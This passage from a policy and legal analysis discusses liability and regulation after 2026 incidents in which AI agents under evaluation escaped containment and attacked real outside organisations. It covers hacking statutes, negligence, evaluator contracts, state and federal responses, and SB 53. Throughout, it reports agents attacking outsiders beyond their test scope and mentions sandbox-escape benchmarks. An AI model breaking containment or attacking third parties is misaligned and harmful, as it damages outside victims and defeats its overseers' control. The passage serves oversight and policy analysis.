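Criminal laws against hacking fit these incidents badly because they depend on what a person intended or knew. The main offences in America's Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally require a person to access a computer intentionally or knowingly without authorisation. The basic offence in Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires the person to know that the access is unauthorised. An agent is not a legal person, and none of the developers asked its agents to attack a real organisation. A prosecutor's case might be stronger if staff kept a test running after they learned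 that its agents were attacking outsiders, but knowing about a risk is different from intending the attack.

A victim can bring a negligence claim without proving intent, but it would have to show that the developer or evaluator owed it a duty of care, did not take reasonable care, and so caused its loss. A published containment standard would help a court decide what reasonable care means, and a developer would have a stronger defence if it had followed the standard. However, courts often limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, which could include the cost of hiring investigators and replacing credentials.

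The state AI laws do little to fill this gap. New York's law gives victims no right to sue under it, as IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher, explains. In California and Illinois, only the attorney general can seek penalties under the state's law.

Victims may also lack evidence. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the party that caused the harm may hold the main records and may not look at them until something else prompts it to, as happened at Anthropic. A legal duty to keep and search records would therefore help victims even if it created no new right to compensation.

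Contracts between developers and evaluators can be more specific. Suppose an evaluator discovers in October that one version of its harness had an open connection in the spring. An ordinary contract may require the evaluator to warn only the customer whose test caused trouble. A commentary in SC Media proposes giving every customer whose runs used the faulty version a right to be told. Customers could also ask the evaluator to check their old runs against the faulty set-up and report the result.

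To make this possible, the evaluator would keep a dated record of each run, including the harness version, network rules, target list and active safeguards. Without such records, it might have to reconstruct months of work by hand. According to the commentary, Irregular notified affected parties and has since improved its documentation, but a contract would make these steps mandatory. This looks like one of the easiest improvements to make, since automated systems already have most of the information when a run starts.

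Developers can readily enforce such contracts by refusing to give models to a careless evaluator. Evaluators have much less power over developers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators, and he wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Contracts also do little to protect third parties, such as the real company that shared a name with Irregular's invented one and had no reason to have an agreement with Irregular.

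### What officials have done so far

Official inquiries have so far mostly gathered information rather than settled who was responsible. Hugging Face contacted the FBI before it knew whose agents had attacked it, according to Lowenstein Sandler. A group of state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, and a Senate committee heard from experts in September. The records could be important if a state brings a case, but whether OpenAI broke the law remains undecided.

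On October 4, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by early February 2027. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the force's job as coordinating federal policy. That makes it a poor substitute for the federal investigative body that some critics of the OpenAI investigation want.

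California has gone further towards new rules. On November 18 it recommended legislation on safety and security standards, ongoing oversight of developers, and the state's response to emergencies, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026). These proposals are not yet binding. The state's first yearly summary of critical safety incidents, due from January 2027, may be an early test of SB 53. If it includes few or none of the 2026 cases, the law's definition of a critical safety incident is probably too narrow for the government to learn of containment failures.

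### Should the rules be binding?

Supporters of binding rules argue that the public cannot rely on promises that companies are free to break. State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said California had to lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Google's silence about its break-ins supports the argument for binding rules, as does OpenAI's containment failure in September, weeks after it announced new controls. But SB 53, a binding law, had been in force since January, so such a law also achieves little if it does not cover the failure.

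The federal government has preferred cooperating with AI companies to regulating them, an approach the vice president praised, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The accord states, however, that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Bipartisan bills in Congress would require audits, incident reports, tests before release and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November, according to Tam in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

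Some developers are also calling for tighter rules, as the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI did again on November 30 (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*). Anthropic has drafted a federal bill under which outside evaluators, registered with the Department of Commerce, would regularly review the largest developers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Most of the 2026 break-ins would probably not meet that test. The bill would also override some state laws on incident reports and outside evaluation, so it could remove some duties as well as add them.

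Opponents of detailed rules worry that the rules will soon be out of date. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with mandatory transparency because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warns that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies and that waiting can leave society exposed to serious risks. It favours SB 53's approach, in which companies design their own protections and governments check their claims. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, though the report also recommends that California strengthen outside assessment and incident reporting.

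The worry about outdated rules is justified for technical details. A law passed in March 2026 that named one kind of container as safe would have become outdated as quickly as that month's SandboxEscapeBench results. A rule that one run must not be able to leave anything behind for another run should last much longer, because it specifies an outcome and allows any method of achieving it. Legislators could put such outcomes into law and let a technical agency update the tests for meeting them.

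Binding rules might also discourage disclosure. If finding an incident can lead to a fine, a company's lawyers may advise it not to search old records too carefully. SB 53 reduces this problem by penalising developers for failing to report an incident, but not for the incident itself. But a report can still reveal that the developer broke its own framework, which does carry a fine. Lower penalties for developers that find and promptly report their own failures would help, as long as developers that hide failures face the full penalty.
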